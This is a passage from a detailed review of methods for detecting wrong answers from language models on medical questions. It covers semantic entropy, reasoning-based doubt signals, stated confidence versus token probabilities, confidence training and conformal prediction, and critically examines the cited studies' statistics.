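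Something is also wrong with the calibration figures for this field. The reported average of GPT-4.1's ECE and Brier score is 0.016. A Brier score that low would require high confidence in nearly every right answer and low confidence in nearly every wrong one, so the AUROC would be close to 1.

### Signs of doubt in the reasoning

Generating ten answers takes about ten times as much compute as generating one, and reasoning models produce long answers. Testoni and Calixto therefore looked for signs of uncertainty in a single answer. They had noticed that the output of reasoning models contains self-directed questions and the word "Wait" where the model seems to reconsider.

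One of their examples describes a tall young man with unusually flexible joints and sudden, ripping chest pain that spreads to his back. He has a known heart murmur, and the candidate must choose which murmur a doctor would hear. DeepSeek-R1-70B proposes a tear in the wall of the aorta. It then writes "Wait" several times, because the murmur it predicts is not among the options, and chooses one typical of an aortic valve with two flaps instead of three. This hesitation was probably justified, because the man's build suggests Marfan syndrome, a connective-tissue disorder that more typically affects the mitral valve, and another option describes a mitral murmur.

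The method counts the tokens in the reasoning, the questions the model asks itself and the occurrences of "Wait". A regression then combines the counts into an estimate of whether the answer is right. For DeepSeek-R1-70B, the fitted formula was:

estimate = 0.827 − 0.093 × tokens − 0.020 × questions − 0.084 × waits

The three counts are on a common scale, so their coefficients are comparable. The constant is close to the model's accuracy, which suggests that a count of zero means an average response. Longer reasoning and more "Wait"s both lower the estimate, while the number of questions barely changes it.

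Testoni and Calixto fitted the regression on 40% of the questions and tested it on the rest. These are the results for the common specialties:

| Score | DeepSeek-R1-70B AUROC | DeepSeek-R1-70B ECE | s1.1-32B AUROC | s1.1-32B ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.661 | 0.168 | 0.735 | 0.159 |
| Signs of doubt | 0.793 | 0.014 | 0.769 | 0.039 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.837 | 0.051 | 0.861 | 0.065 |

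For DeepSeek-R1-70B, the lower-compute method performs nearly as well as semantic entropy. The difference of 0.044 could be due to chance, since the test questions include only about 80 errors. For s1.1-32B, the difference is twice as large. The method's low calibration errors are less impressive because its regression was trained on answers already marked right or wrong, while semantic entropy used no such labels. On the less common specialties, the method worked for DeepSeek-R1-70B but brought little improvement for s1.1-32B.

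A more serious problem is that "Wait" has opposite meanings in the two models. For s1.1-32B its coefficient is +0.071, so among responses of equal length, those with more "Wait"s are more likely to be right. *Oops, Wait* (2026) offers a possible reason. It tracked how probable the final answer was at each point in the reasoning and found that "Wait" tends to introduce a new line of thought before that probability jumps, and a routine double-check of a settled answer afterward. Frequent "Wait"s may therefore be a sign of difficulty in a model that mostly uses the word the first way, and just a sign of thoroughness in one that mostly uses it the second way. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) similarly found that words such as "wait" and "but" were about as common after a model had settled on its answer as before.

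Longer reasoning is a more consistent sign of a wrong answer, though not a universal one. Moëll, Sand Aronsson and Akbar (2025), in *Medical reasoning in LLMs*, ran the full-sized DeepSeek-R1 on 100 MedQA questions. It got 93 right, and the wrong answers tended to have longer reasoning. They suggest reasoning under 5,000 characters as a practical sign that an answer is correct, but with only seven errors, that threshold is a guess. *U-Space* (2026) found the same tendency on four benchmarks, where the median wrong answer had between 1.3 and 4.8 times as much reasoning as the median right one. But the two distributions overlapped a great deal, so length was a poor guide to whether any single answer was right.

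There are also counterexamples. *MedReflect* (2025) trained models to reflect on and correct their medical answers, and their right and wrong responses had almost the same average length on MedQA and PubMedQA. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026), a combination of six signals fitted on mathematics problems brought no gain on other datasets. In the same experiments, a high probability for the final answer indicated a right answer when the model's reasoning mode was off and a wrong one when it was on, although the weights were identical.

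A hospital that wanted to use such signs would have to fit them to its own model and questions, and probably refit them after every update. It would also need access to the model's reasoning, which many commercial providers hide, whereas semantic entropy can be computed from the answers alone.

### Prompting does little to prevent errors

In a preregistered experiment, Eryılmaz and colleagues compared preventing model errors through careful prompting with detecting them. They tested 12 prompting techniques, from asking for a direct answer to having the model check its work in several passes. Seven open models answered questions from five datasets, with ten random seeds for each combination.

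The prompting techniques made little difference to accuracy, and one chosen without testing would be about as likely to lower it as to raise it. In 176 comparisons with the plain prompt, the technique did significantly better in 52 and significantly worse in 54. Prompts that asked for careful reasoning in a single pass raised accuracy by an average of 1.3 percentage points, while prompts that asked for several passes of verification lowered it by 1.5. The best technique raised it by 2.9 points.

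In a separate run, the models answered each question ten times with the plain prompt. There are two ways to use these ten answers. Self-consistency, a popular technique, takes a majority vote and discards the rest. That changed accuracy by only 0.15 points, because the majority answer is usually the one the model would have given anyway. The other way is to use the entropy of the ten answers as a warning, and it costs nothing extra once the answers exist:

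| Dataset | Task | AUROC | Accuracy gain from withholding the less certain half |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongHealth | Questions about long patient records | 0.73 | 10.2 points |
| BioASQ | Life-science questions | 0.69 | 10.3 points |
| PubMedQA | Yes, no or maybe about an abstract | 0.58 | 4.9 points |
| MIMIC-IV-ED | What happens to an emergency patient next | 0.56 | 4.3 points |

All four gains were larger than those from withholding half the answers at random. The method of grouping free-text answers made little difference to the AUROC, which was 0.692 with an entailment model and 0.686 with simple rules.

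The gain of 4.9 points on PubMedQA is small for the amount of review it requires. If a model gets 750 of 1,000 questions right and passes the 500 less certain answers to a clinician, its accuracy on the rest rises from 75% to 79.9%. About 100 of the 250 errors are still among the answers it gives. The clinician has to read 500 answers to find the other 150 errors, while a random half would contain about 125.

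### Why the same method works on one dataset and not another

Eryılmaz and colleagues attribute the difference between datasets to how consistently the models answered when asked the same question repeatedly. On LongHealth, self-agreement averaged 0.94 for right answers and 0.77 for wrong ones. On MIMIC-IV-ED, it averaged 0.83 and 0.79. Answers about these emergency patients changed fairly often, but almost as often when they were right as when they were wrong, so disagreement did little to identify wrong answers.

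A simplified detector shows how large the difference has to be. Suppose it only notes whether all ten answers agree. Its AUROC is then:

AUROC = 0.5 + (share of right answers that are unanimous − share of wrong answers that are unanimous) ÷ 2

An AUROC of 0.73 requires unanimity to be 46 percentage points more common among right answers than among wrong ones, while an AUROC of 0.58 requires a difference of only 16 points. With a 16-point difference, if 80% of the right answers are unanimous, 64% of the wrong ones are too.

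The tasks probably account for much of this. The answer to a LongHealth question is somewhere in the record, so a model that finds it will give it every time, and one that misses it has to guess. In the emergency task, the correct answer is the decision that doctors made, partly for reasons that the record may not contain. A model is likely to apply the same rule of thumb each time, and the rule is sometimes wrong. In PubMedQA, the model reads the same abstract on every attempt, and many of its errors are a firm "yes" or "no" where the annotators chose "maybe". There is no reason to expect such an error to change on the next attempt.

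The PubMedQA result may be less precise than it appears. It is based on 1,990 answers, and since the test set has 500 questions, they probably come from four models answering the same questions. Models tend to get the same questions wrong, so the 95% interval of 0.56 to 0.60 is too narrow if it treats the answers as independent. Even a much wider interval would stay well below the 0.84 and 0.86 that Testoni and Calixto found for reasoning models on exam questions.

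Their experiment used different models, four options instead of three, and a new order of options each time, so it is unclear how much of the gap is due to the shuffling. A researcher could test this by listing the labels yes, no and maybe in a different order in each prompt.

### Newer models

Nobody seems to have published a test of semantic entropy on medical questions with the strongest models of 2026. The closest published test used GPT-4.1, a model more than a year old. Results from other subjects suggest that repeated answers disagree less often as models improve, which leaves semantic entropy with less signal for detecting wrong answers.

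*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on questions from the American law school admission test, asking each question five times. On one official test, all five answers agreed on 92% to 97% of the questions, and nearly all of the few errors were the same in all five. Semantic entropy can't detect such unanimous errors, which a later section discusses.

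Ding found that GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time on 77% of the graduate-level science questions, and that 48% of those answers were wrong. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini was about as accurate but less consistent, so its consistency was a better guide to whether an answer was correct. The runs came from students who wrote their own prompts, but Ding repeated the comparison with one fixed prompt on 48 questions and saw the same pattern. A smaller, exploratory check on Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 also found confident errors, some of them shared with the GPT models.

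Reasoning may be part of the cause. Althoubi tested two Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on and off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on. For the 32-billion-parameter model on a set of ten-option questions, the chance rose from 59% to 77%. The models also made fewer errors with reasoning on, but the remaining errors are harder to find by repeating the question. Testoni and Calixto's two reasoning models still had high AUROCs, presumably because their right answers agreed even more than their wrong ones.

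Some new models make repeated sampling unnecessary for multiple-choice questions. Yang, Vrettos and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of System 1 Models in Medicine*, tested four models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna Decisions, that write no text and return a probability for every option in one step. For a model that answers without reasoning, ten samples are only a rough estimate of those probabilities. When the four models withheld the less confident half of their answers, accuracy on text tasks rose from between 76% and 83% to between 96% and 99%. (The AUROC of 0.99 that Yang and colleagues report on MedQA measures how well the probabilities pick out the correct option, so it can't be compared with the error-detection figures above.)

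Many of those text tasks require only identifying what a report states, which is easier than answering most exam questions. On the tasks where Yang and colleagues compared the two types of model directly, ordinary models of the same families were 3 to 5 percentage points more accurate. However, they took between 5 and 30 seconds per request, while the other type took less than half a second. Semantic entropy would multiply the ordinary models' time by ten. For a hospital with thousands of routine questions a day, it may well be better to use the quick probabilities and keep the slower model for questions where those probabilities are low.

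## Asking a model how confident it is

Asking a model how confident it is takes one extra line in the prompt, whereas semantic entropy requires about ten answers to every question. The model replies with a number that a doctor can read directly. The method also works with commercial models whose providers hide the token probabilities.

### Three ways to ask

The most direct way is to ask the model for a percentage along with its answer. In *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025) told models to give a letter and then rate their confidence from 0 to 100. A variant is to ask for a percentage for every option, with the percentages adding up to 100.

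The second way is to ask for confidence in a separate prompt. In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) had each model answer and explain, then pasted the question and answer into a new prompt that asked for a rating. The prompt oddly asks the model to rate the "uncertainty" on a scale where 100 means definitely certain. A model that took the word literally would reverse the scale, but the fairly good calibration they found suggests that this rarely happened.

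The third way, P(True), doesn't rely on a stated number. The prompt shows the question and the proposed answer and asks whether the answer is true or false. A program then reads the probability that the model gives to "True" as its next word. Some probability goes to other words, so it helps to rescale:

P(True) = p("True") ÷ (p("True") + p("False"))

If the model assigns a probability of 0.72 to "True" and 0.18 to "False", P(True) is 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.18) = 0.80. This score can take any value between 0 and 1, while stated percentages cluster on a few round numbers and produce many ties. The score also applies to the answer as a whole, so it doesn't fall merely because the same answer could be phrased in different ways. But computing it requires token probabilities, and, as with all self-verification, models tend to rate their own wrong answers as correct.

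### Twelve models, right and wrong

Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions*, tested twelve models on 1,965 multiple-choice questions. These were 655 questions from 2023 licensing exams in five specialties, including psychiatry and general surgery, plus two GPT-4 rewordings of each. Two physicians checked a fifth of the questions and found that the rewording hadn't changed the clinical meaning. Each model had to divide 100% among the four options to show how confident it was in each.

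Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o were the most accurate, at about 74%, and Qwen2-7B was the least, at 46%. Less accurate models tended to be more confident (r = −0.40). Qwen2-7B's confidence averaged 76%, while GPT-4o's averaged 63%, which is too low for its accuracy.

The headline result is that mean confidence differed by only 0.6 to 5.4 percentage points between right and wrong answers. The detailed results don't quite match that range. Llama 3 70B has a gap of 5.9 points, and four of the weaker models were slightly more confident when they were wrong. Here are five of the twelve:

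| Model | Accuracy | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | Gap | Estimated AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74.0% | 70.5% | 67.4% | 3.2 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | 73.8% | 64.4% | 59.0% | 5.4 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4 | 66.0% | 84.5% | 83.3% | 1.2 | 0.51 |
| Llama 3 70B | 63.4% | 59.5% | 53.6% | 5.9 | 0.57 |
| Qwen2-7B | 46.0% | 74.5% | 76.4% | −1.9 | 0.47 |

Omar and colleagues don't report AUROCs. The last column is a rough estimate from the means and standard deviations they do report:

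AUROC ≈ Φ(gap ÷ √(SD when right² + SD when wrong²))

Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The estimate assumes that the confidence ratings roughly follow a bell curve and that the standard deviations measure their spread across individual answers.

### Why a small gap makes a poor cut-off

GPT-4o's ratings had a standard deviation of about 16 points when it was right and 14 when it was wrong, so with a gap of 5.4 points, the two groups overlap almost completely. If a hospital sent every answer with a confidence below 60% to a clinician, it would, on the same assumptions, send 53% of the wrong answers and 39% of the right ones. Out of 1,000 answers, the clinician would receive 428, of which 138 (32%) would be wrong, compared with 26% in a random sample. Raising the cut-off would catch more errors, but it would also send the clinician nearly as large a share of the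 right answers.

However, the AUROC depends as much on the spread of the ratings as on the gap. Llama 3 70B has the largest gap in the table, but its ratings vary so widely that its estimated AUROC is below that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose gap is about half as large. If a model's stated confidence were 70% for every right answer and 69% for every wrong one, its gap would be only one point, but its AUROC would be 1. Suppose another model's stated confidence were 90% for every right answer, 91% for nine in ten wrong answers and 0% for the tenth. Its average confidence would be 8 points higher for right answers than for wrong ones, but its AUROC would be 0.1, because only a tenth of the wrong answers have lower confidence than the right ones.

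### Stated numbers and token probabilities

Bentegeac and colleagues measured the AUROC directly. They gave nine models 2,522 MedQA questions and compared the stated confidence with the probability of the answer letter. The models almost always stated more than 80, in multiples of five, and GPT-3.5 typically stated 100. The letter's probability was a better guide to errors for every model:

| Model | AUROC of stated confidence | AUROC of token probability |
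|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4 | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.87 |

GPT-4o got 89% of the questions right, which leaves about 110 errors in 1,000 answers. At the best cut-off for each score, stated confidence would flag about 81 of those errors, along with 303 right answers, while token probability would flag 96 errors and 187 right answers. Bentegeac and colleagues chose the cut-offs on the same questions, so both results slightly overstate performance. Token probability also did better on MedMCQA and on Chinese and French exams.

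A model generates its stated confidence as text, so it can write "95" after choosing an answer letter to which it assigned a probability of only 60%. Bentegeac and colleagues suggest that models learn to exaggerate from their training text, where people often use numbers for emphasis. The form of the request also matters. GPT-4o reported far lower confidence when Omar and colleagues had it divide 100% among the answer options, although the questions also differed.

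Token probability may have a smaller advantage for models that reason before answering. The models in this comparison were told to give only the answer letter and a confidence number. Once a model has written an explanation that ends in B, it assigns the letter B a probability close to 1, even if the explanation included doubts earlier. This would fit the weak results of token probabilities on Testoni and Calixto's two reasoning models.

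Free-text answers have no single letter to read a probability from. Physicians marked answers from GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Llama 3 to open-ended diagnosis and treatment questions. Agreement among fifteen sampled answers was usually a better signal of correctness than stated confidence or token probability. Comparing numerical representations of the samples' meaning gave AUROCs of up to 0.79. But nearly all the agreement scores fell between 0.8 and 1.0, so they would need recalibrating before anyone could read them as probabilities. Stated confidence was almost always too high, though it separated right from wrong answers better in GPT-4 and Llama 3 than in the older models. Most of the measures performed worse on treatment questions than on diagnosis questions, perhaps because several treatments can be partly right.

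### Questions with no right option

MetaMedQA, a test by Griot and colleagues, extends MedQA with confidence ratings, questions whose correct answer is missing from the options, and questions that nobody could answer. In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning*, Nazzal (2026) reports that Griot and colleagues concluded that models lack essential metacognition, the ability to judge one's own knowledge.

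That conclusion now looks too broad. *Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* (2026) reports results for two OpenAI models on 1,373 MetaMedQA items. GPT-4.1-nano, a small model, had an AUROC of 0.582 and an ECE of 0.276, while GPT-5.5 had an AUROC of 0.819 and an ECE of 0.062. GPT-5.5 also recognised 68% of the missing answers and 56% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 19% and 26% for the small model. However, GPT-5.5's average confidence was still high when its answers were wrong.

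The same small model did much better on a narrower task. Nazzal wrote 45 cases in which the evidence pointed to Alzheimer-type decline or to depression with varying strength, and presented each in three formats. GPT-4.1-nano's confidence averaged 85% when the evidence was strong and clear and 64% when it was balanced and incomplete. The AUROC was 0.876, but this could easily be far off because the model made only seven errors in 108 scored answers, and they came from a handful of cases. Five of the errors were on cases with moderate, conflicting evidence for Alzheimer's, where the model's accuracy was 44% and its confidence 73%.

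In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) report that accuracy fell as uncertainty increased, and that confidence did not match accuracy. They ran two experiments on 500 MedMCQA questions. In the first, they added warnings to the prompt, such as a note that some clinical details might be incomplete. Neither accuracy nor confidence changed much. GPT-4o's accuracy went from 78.4% without a warning to 80.4% with the strongest one, and its confidence from 90.9% to 89.5%. The warnings were false, since no details had been removed from the questions, and there was no reason for confidence to fall when accuracy had not. The researchers nevertheless count the steady confidence as a failure.

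In the second experiment, they replaced the correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer", which then counted as the right choice:

| Model | Accuracy, original options | Confidence, original options | Chose "insufficient information" | Confidence, correct option removed | Wrong with confidence above 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.8% | 80.9% | 19.2% | 69.1% | 18.6% |
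| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 90.9% | 38.2% | 86.3% | 42.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 70.6% | 90.1% | 36.8% | 87.1% | 42.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.0% | 90.8% | 15.6% | 97.0% | 82.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 49.8% | 98.7% | 23.8% | 99.8% | 76.0% |

GPT-5 was the best calibrated on the original questions, and its confidence fell by 12 points when the correct option was removed, while Llama's rose by 6. So the claim that confidence is insensitive to missing information applies much more to the small open models than to GPT-5, even though GPT-5 rarely chose the new option.

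This experiment removes the correct option but leaves the patient information intact. A model that can name the nerve involved in meralgia paraesthetica has enough information even when the options omit that nerve, so "insufficient information" would be false. "None of these" would have been a fairer option. The comparison with token probabilities also needs checking. Llama's stated confidence averaged 97%, while the average probability of its chosen letter was 28%, barely above the 25% of an even split. Either the model was close to guessing on almost every question or the program read the probabilities at the wrong point in the output.

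### Leading proprietary models

Boie and colleagues tested six proprietary models on 2,000 MedMCQA questions, 100 from each of 20 specialties. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE), at 0.060, followed by GPT-5 at 0.063. Gemini 2.5 was second in accuracy, at 90.4%, but fifth in calibration (0.094) because it was overconfident. GPT-4o had the highest error, at 0.127.

Averaged over the models, the ECE ranged from 0.041 for questions about skin to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine. With 100 questions per specialty, even a perfectly calibrated model would have a measured ECE of a few hundredths, so the lower figure may be mostly noise. Boie and colleagues incorrectly write that an ECE of 0.10 means at least one confidently wrong recommendation in ten. A model that is always right but always states 90% confidence also has an ECE of 0.10. They don't report AUROCs,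 so we can't tell from their results whether the ratings would help anyone find the errors.

*Jev in Medicine* (Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho, 2026) measured this for a much newer model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, which stated its probabilities in text. It compared GPT-6 Sol with Jev, which, like GPT-6 Luna Decisions, returns only option probabilities. On MetaMedQA with medium reasoning, GPT-6 Sol's stated probabilities had an AUROC of 0.801, but 180 of its 237 errors came with a probability of at least 90%. The AUROC was still this high because most of the right answers had even higher probabilities. A cut-off at 90% would miss three-quarters of the errors. With a stricter cut-off, GPT-6 Sol answered 53% of the questions, with 94.2% accuracy.

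Jev had a better AUROC than GPT-6 Sol, 0.845, and its confidence was 90% or above on only 48 of its 346 errors. But Jev made more errors overall, and GPT-6 Sol was at least as accurate when both answered a similar share of the questions. On a harder set of diagnostic cases, GPT-6 Sol had the better AUROC, 0.768 compared with 0.645 for Jev.

Models like Jev are a partial workaround when token probabilities are hidden. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (Freyer, Glauert and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 of them on all 1,273 MedQA test questions in October 2026 and found AUROCs from 0.766 to 0.901. The most accurate model, GPT-6 Luna Decisions, gave 979 answers a probability of at least 0.90, and 26 of these were wrong. The other 292 answers contained 111 errors, so a clinician who reviewed those 292 answers, 23% of the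 total, would find 81% of the errors.

That is good error detection, but using a better model may help more. GPT-6.1 Sol, which writes text, got 3.1% of the same questions wrong without any review. That is close to the 2.7% error rate that remained with Luna Decisions after a clinician took over nearly a quarter of the questions.

Models that report equally high probabilities can also differ in accuracy. Among answers at 0.90 or above, Jev and a rival called Solar Decide both had an average probability of about 98%, but Jev was right on 98% of them and Solar Decide on 89%. Jev's probability for its chosen answer also changed between repeated runs on more than half of the questions. The changes were usually small, but if answers below 0.90 go to a clinician, an answer at 0.89 on one run and 0.91 on the next would be reviewed only the first time.

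On some exams, the newest models make too few errors to study. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) reports an AUROC only when a model gives at least five wrong answers, so it has none for GPT-6 Sol on one specialist exam. Small samples also weaken the less favourable results. *Evaluation of multiple generative large language models on neurology board-style questions* reports no significant correlation between stated confidence and accuracy for ChatGPT-5 or Gemini 2.5, but judging by its p-values, it used only about a hundred questions.

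### Training the confidence

All of these tests use the model's confidence unchanged, but developers can also train it. In *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026), a simple recalibration that adjusted a single number removed most of the calibration error of two overconfident open models. Even after recalibration, withholding uncertain answers helped substantially only for the most accurate model.

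Li, Shung and Stadie (2026), in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, aim to improve the ranking as well. Their method, SuffiCE, trains a model to predict whether it can answer correctly from the evidence it has. It works in four steps:

1. A program makes several versions of each case by hiding different parts of the record, such as the imaging or the laboratory tests.
2. The model answers each version ten times, and the share of right answers is its success rate.
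3. A copy of the model reads the same version and must choose between A (answer now) and S (seek more information). Its confidence is the probability of A, rescaled so that A and S add up to 1.
4. Training adjusts the copy until this confidence matches the success rate.

Training minimises −s ln c − (1 − s) ln(1 − c), where s is the success rate and c is the confidence. This loss is lowest when c equals s. Like P(True), SuffiCE reads a probability from one word, but it does so before there is an answer to judge. It doesn't train the model to state a better numerical confidence.

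One test case describes a two-day-old boy with green vomit, a swollen belly and no first stool. The diagnosis is Hirschsprung disease, in which part of the bowel lacks nerve cells. A 9-billion-parameter Qwen model was right in 20% of its attempts with the history alone, 40% with an X-ray, and 100% once the biopsy was added. Before training, its confidence was at least 96% in all three versions. After training, it was 50%, 51% and 97%, respectively. That is still too high for the history alone, but confidence now rises when the biopsy settles the diagnosis.

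Li and colleagues tested the method on emergency admissions for four abdominal diseases, on cases derived from MedQA and on general questions that need several facts. These are the MedQA results for three of their four models:

| Model | Brier, stated | Brier, untrained probability | Brier, SuffiCE | AUROC, stated | AUROC, untrained probability | AUROC, SuffiCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.250 | 0.132 | 0.103 | 0.739 | 0.763 | 0.773 |
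| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.174 | 0.143 | 0.091 | 0.772 | 0.744 | 0.826 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.162 | 0.223 | 0.141 | 0.650 | 0.707 | 0.795 |

Across all models and datasets, SuffiCE cut the Brier score of the untrained probability by 20% to 60% and raised the AUROC by up to 0.16. These Brier scores measure the squared distance from the success rate, so they aren't comparable with those from other experiments. Rescaling the untrained probability with two fitted numbers can achieve much of the Brier improvement without SuffiCE. For the 9-billion-parameter model on MedQA, rescaling cut the score by half, compared with 60% for SuffiCE. Rescaling can't change the ranking, so the AUROC gains are stronger evidence for SuffiCE. However, the MedQA test set has only 63 cases, and the smallest model's AUROC rose by just 0.01.

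The training also transfers imperfectly. When Li and colleagues trained the 9-billion-parameter model on MedQA cases and tested it on the emergency admissions, its AUROC rose from 0.689 to 0.746, but its Brier score worsened from 0.124 to 0.167. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) instead trained the stated confidence itself, in two small models answering questions about medical images. Their stated confidence still couldn't separate right answers from wrong ones when a question needed several steps of clinical reasoning.

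SuffiCE is also limited as a detector of hallucinated answers because its only inputs are the question and the evidence. If a model answers the same case correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next, both answers get the same confidence. However, SuffiCE is trained on the answer key rather than on disagreement between answers. A case that the model gets wrong ten times out of ten has a training target of zero, so SuffiCE could in principle learn to assign low confidence where repeated sampling would miss the error.

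A hospital can't retrain a commercial model in this way, but it may be able to train a separate model to predict how often the commercial one is right. Li and colleagues also trained Qwen models to predict the success rates of Kimi K2.6 without seeing its answers. The 27-billion-parameter version matched or beat Kimi's own trained estimate on all three datasets by Brier score. Training requires only a set of marked answers from the target model, so the method could work for a commercial model with hidden token probabilities, but nobody seems to have tried this.

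## Sets of answers with a guaranteed error rate

A hospital that sends low-confidence answers to a clinician still doesn't know how many errors remain among the answers it keeps. Conformal prediction, a general statistical method, controls a different error rate. The system returns a set of options instead of a single answer, such as {B} or {B, D}, and the set contains the correct option at a rate that the hospital chooses in advance, say 90% of the time. (A related method, Learn-then-Test, can limit the error rate among the single answers a system keeps.)

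*Correctness Coverage Evaluation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (Ke, Lin and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to MedQA, MedMCQA and the biology and medicine questions of MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, using four open models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. Its version of the method needs only the models' answers, not token probabilities.

### Finding the threshold

The method needs some calibration questions, whose answers are known. It has four steps:

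1. The model answers each calibration question 20 times.
2. Each option gets a score of one minus its share of those answers. An option with 17 of the 20 answers scores 0.15, and one that never comes up scores 1.
3. A program takes the score of the correct option on every calibration question, sorts these scores from smallest to largest, and picks one near the top as the threshold.
4. The model answers a new question 20 times, and the set keeps every option that scores at or below the threshold.

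For n calibration questions, the position of the threshold in the sorted list is:

position = (n + 1) × (1 − error target), rounded up

With 99 calibration questions and an error target of 10%, the threshold is the 90th smallest score, because (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. Suppose that score is 0.80. An option then needs at least four of the model's 20 answers to be included in the set. If the model answers a new question with B 13 times, D five times and A twice, the set is {B, D}.

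To see why this works, we can add the new question to the 99, which gives 100 questions, each with a score for its correct option. If nothing sets the new question apart from the others, its score is equally likely to land in any of the 100 places when the scores are sorted from lowest to highest. It has a 90% chance of landing in the first 90 places, where it is no higher than the threshold, so the correct option is in the set. Ties can only raise that chance.

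This argument assumes exchangeability, meaning that every order of the 100 questions is equally likely. Randomly splitting one pool of questions in two satisfies this assumption. The model doesn't have to be accurate or well calibrated, but a worse model gets a higher threshold and larger sets. An evaluation therefore has to report set size as well as set coverage, because returning all four options every time gives 100% set coverage but no information about which option is correct.

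### An average over questions

The guarantee holds on average over questions, not for any one patient or specialty. If the sets contain the correct diagnosis for all 900 common cases but none of the 100 rare ones, set coverage is 90%, which meets a 90% guarantee.

A test in *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* gives an idea of how uneven set coverage can be. It used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 2,816 MedMCQA questions, with a 90% target and with the model's option probabilities in place of repeated answers. Overall set coverage was 90.5%, but it varied with the size of the set:

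| Options in the set | Share of questions | Set coverage |
|---|---|---|
| One | 23% | 87% |
| Two or three | 52% | about 88% |
| All four | 25% | 100% |

The middle row can be derived from the others. Sets of four always contain the correct answer, so they raise the average coverage. A doctor who saw a single option and assumed it had a 90% chance of being right would be somewhat too trusting.

Set coverage also ranged from 81% in microbiology to 96% in the best-covered subject. Some of that spread is chance, since there were only 74 microbiology questions. A hospital could give each specialty its own guarantee by calibrating it separately, but it would need enough questions in each. The 90% is also an average over the possible calibration sets. With only 99 calibration questions, the true long-run rate can range from about 83% to 95%, depending on which questions are drawn.

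Errors in the answer key can enlarge every set, because right answers that the key marks wrong raise the threshold.

### When the correct option never comes up

Suppose that on 12 of the 99 calibration questions, the model never chooses the correct option in 20 answers. Those 12 questions score 1 and the other 87 score lower, so the threshold, which is the 90th smallest score, is 1. No option can score above 1, so every set contains all four options, which satisfies the guarantee but makes the sets useless. If there are at most nine such questions, at least 90 scores are below 1, and so is the threshold. It might then be 0.80, as above, and the sets can still be informative.

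Conformal prediction can't identify errors that a model repeats consistently. If the model gives the same wrong option in all 20 samples, no threshold below 1 will let the correct option into the set. Either these errors fit within the permitted 10% error rate, or every set has to contain every option.

For the small models that Ke and colleagues tested, they mostly didn't fit. These are the average set sizes at three error targets, from samples of 2,000 questions per dataset:

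| Model | MedQA, 10% | MedQA, 30% | MedQA, 50% | MedMCQA, 10% | MedMCQA, 30% | MedMCQA, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 4.00 | 3.35 | 2.12 | 3.57 | 2.58 | 1.51 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4.00 | 1.94 | 1.06 | 4.00 | 1.91 | 1.01 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 1.54 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 1.17 |

At the 10% target error rate, every MedQA set contained all four options for all four models. The two Qwen models still had full sets on MedQA at a 50% target, so the correct option must have been missing from all 20 answers on about half the calibration questions. At 60%, the larger Qwen model's average set size fell from four to 0.91, so some sets were empty because no option came up often enough.

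Ke and colleagues report that the Qwen models' sets always included the correct option on MedMCQA at the 10% target error rate, and they call this robust performance. But any set that contains every option must include the correct one.

The Llama results have a more serious problem. At the same target, the sets missed the correct option on 14% of questions for the smaller model and on 13% to 20% for the larger one, depending on how the questions were split. Ke and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the method meets its error targets. The larger model's miss rates also contradict its reported set size of 4.00, which would make the miss rate zero. The printed algorithm has a small mistake and would pick the 89th score instead of the 90th in the example above, but with 1,000 calibration questions this raises the miss rate by only a tenth of a percentage point. An error in the program or the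 tables seems likely, so the paper is more useful as a description of the method than as evidence that it works.

The test with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model provides better evidence. It was part of a set of 24 experiments with two models, two languages and three error targets. In all 24, average set coverage was within 0.6 percentage points of the target. Each average came from 100 random splits of a single pool of questions, so exchangeability held by design.

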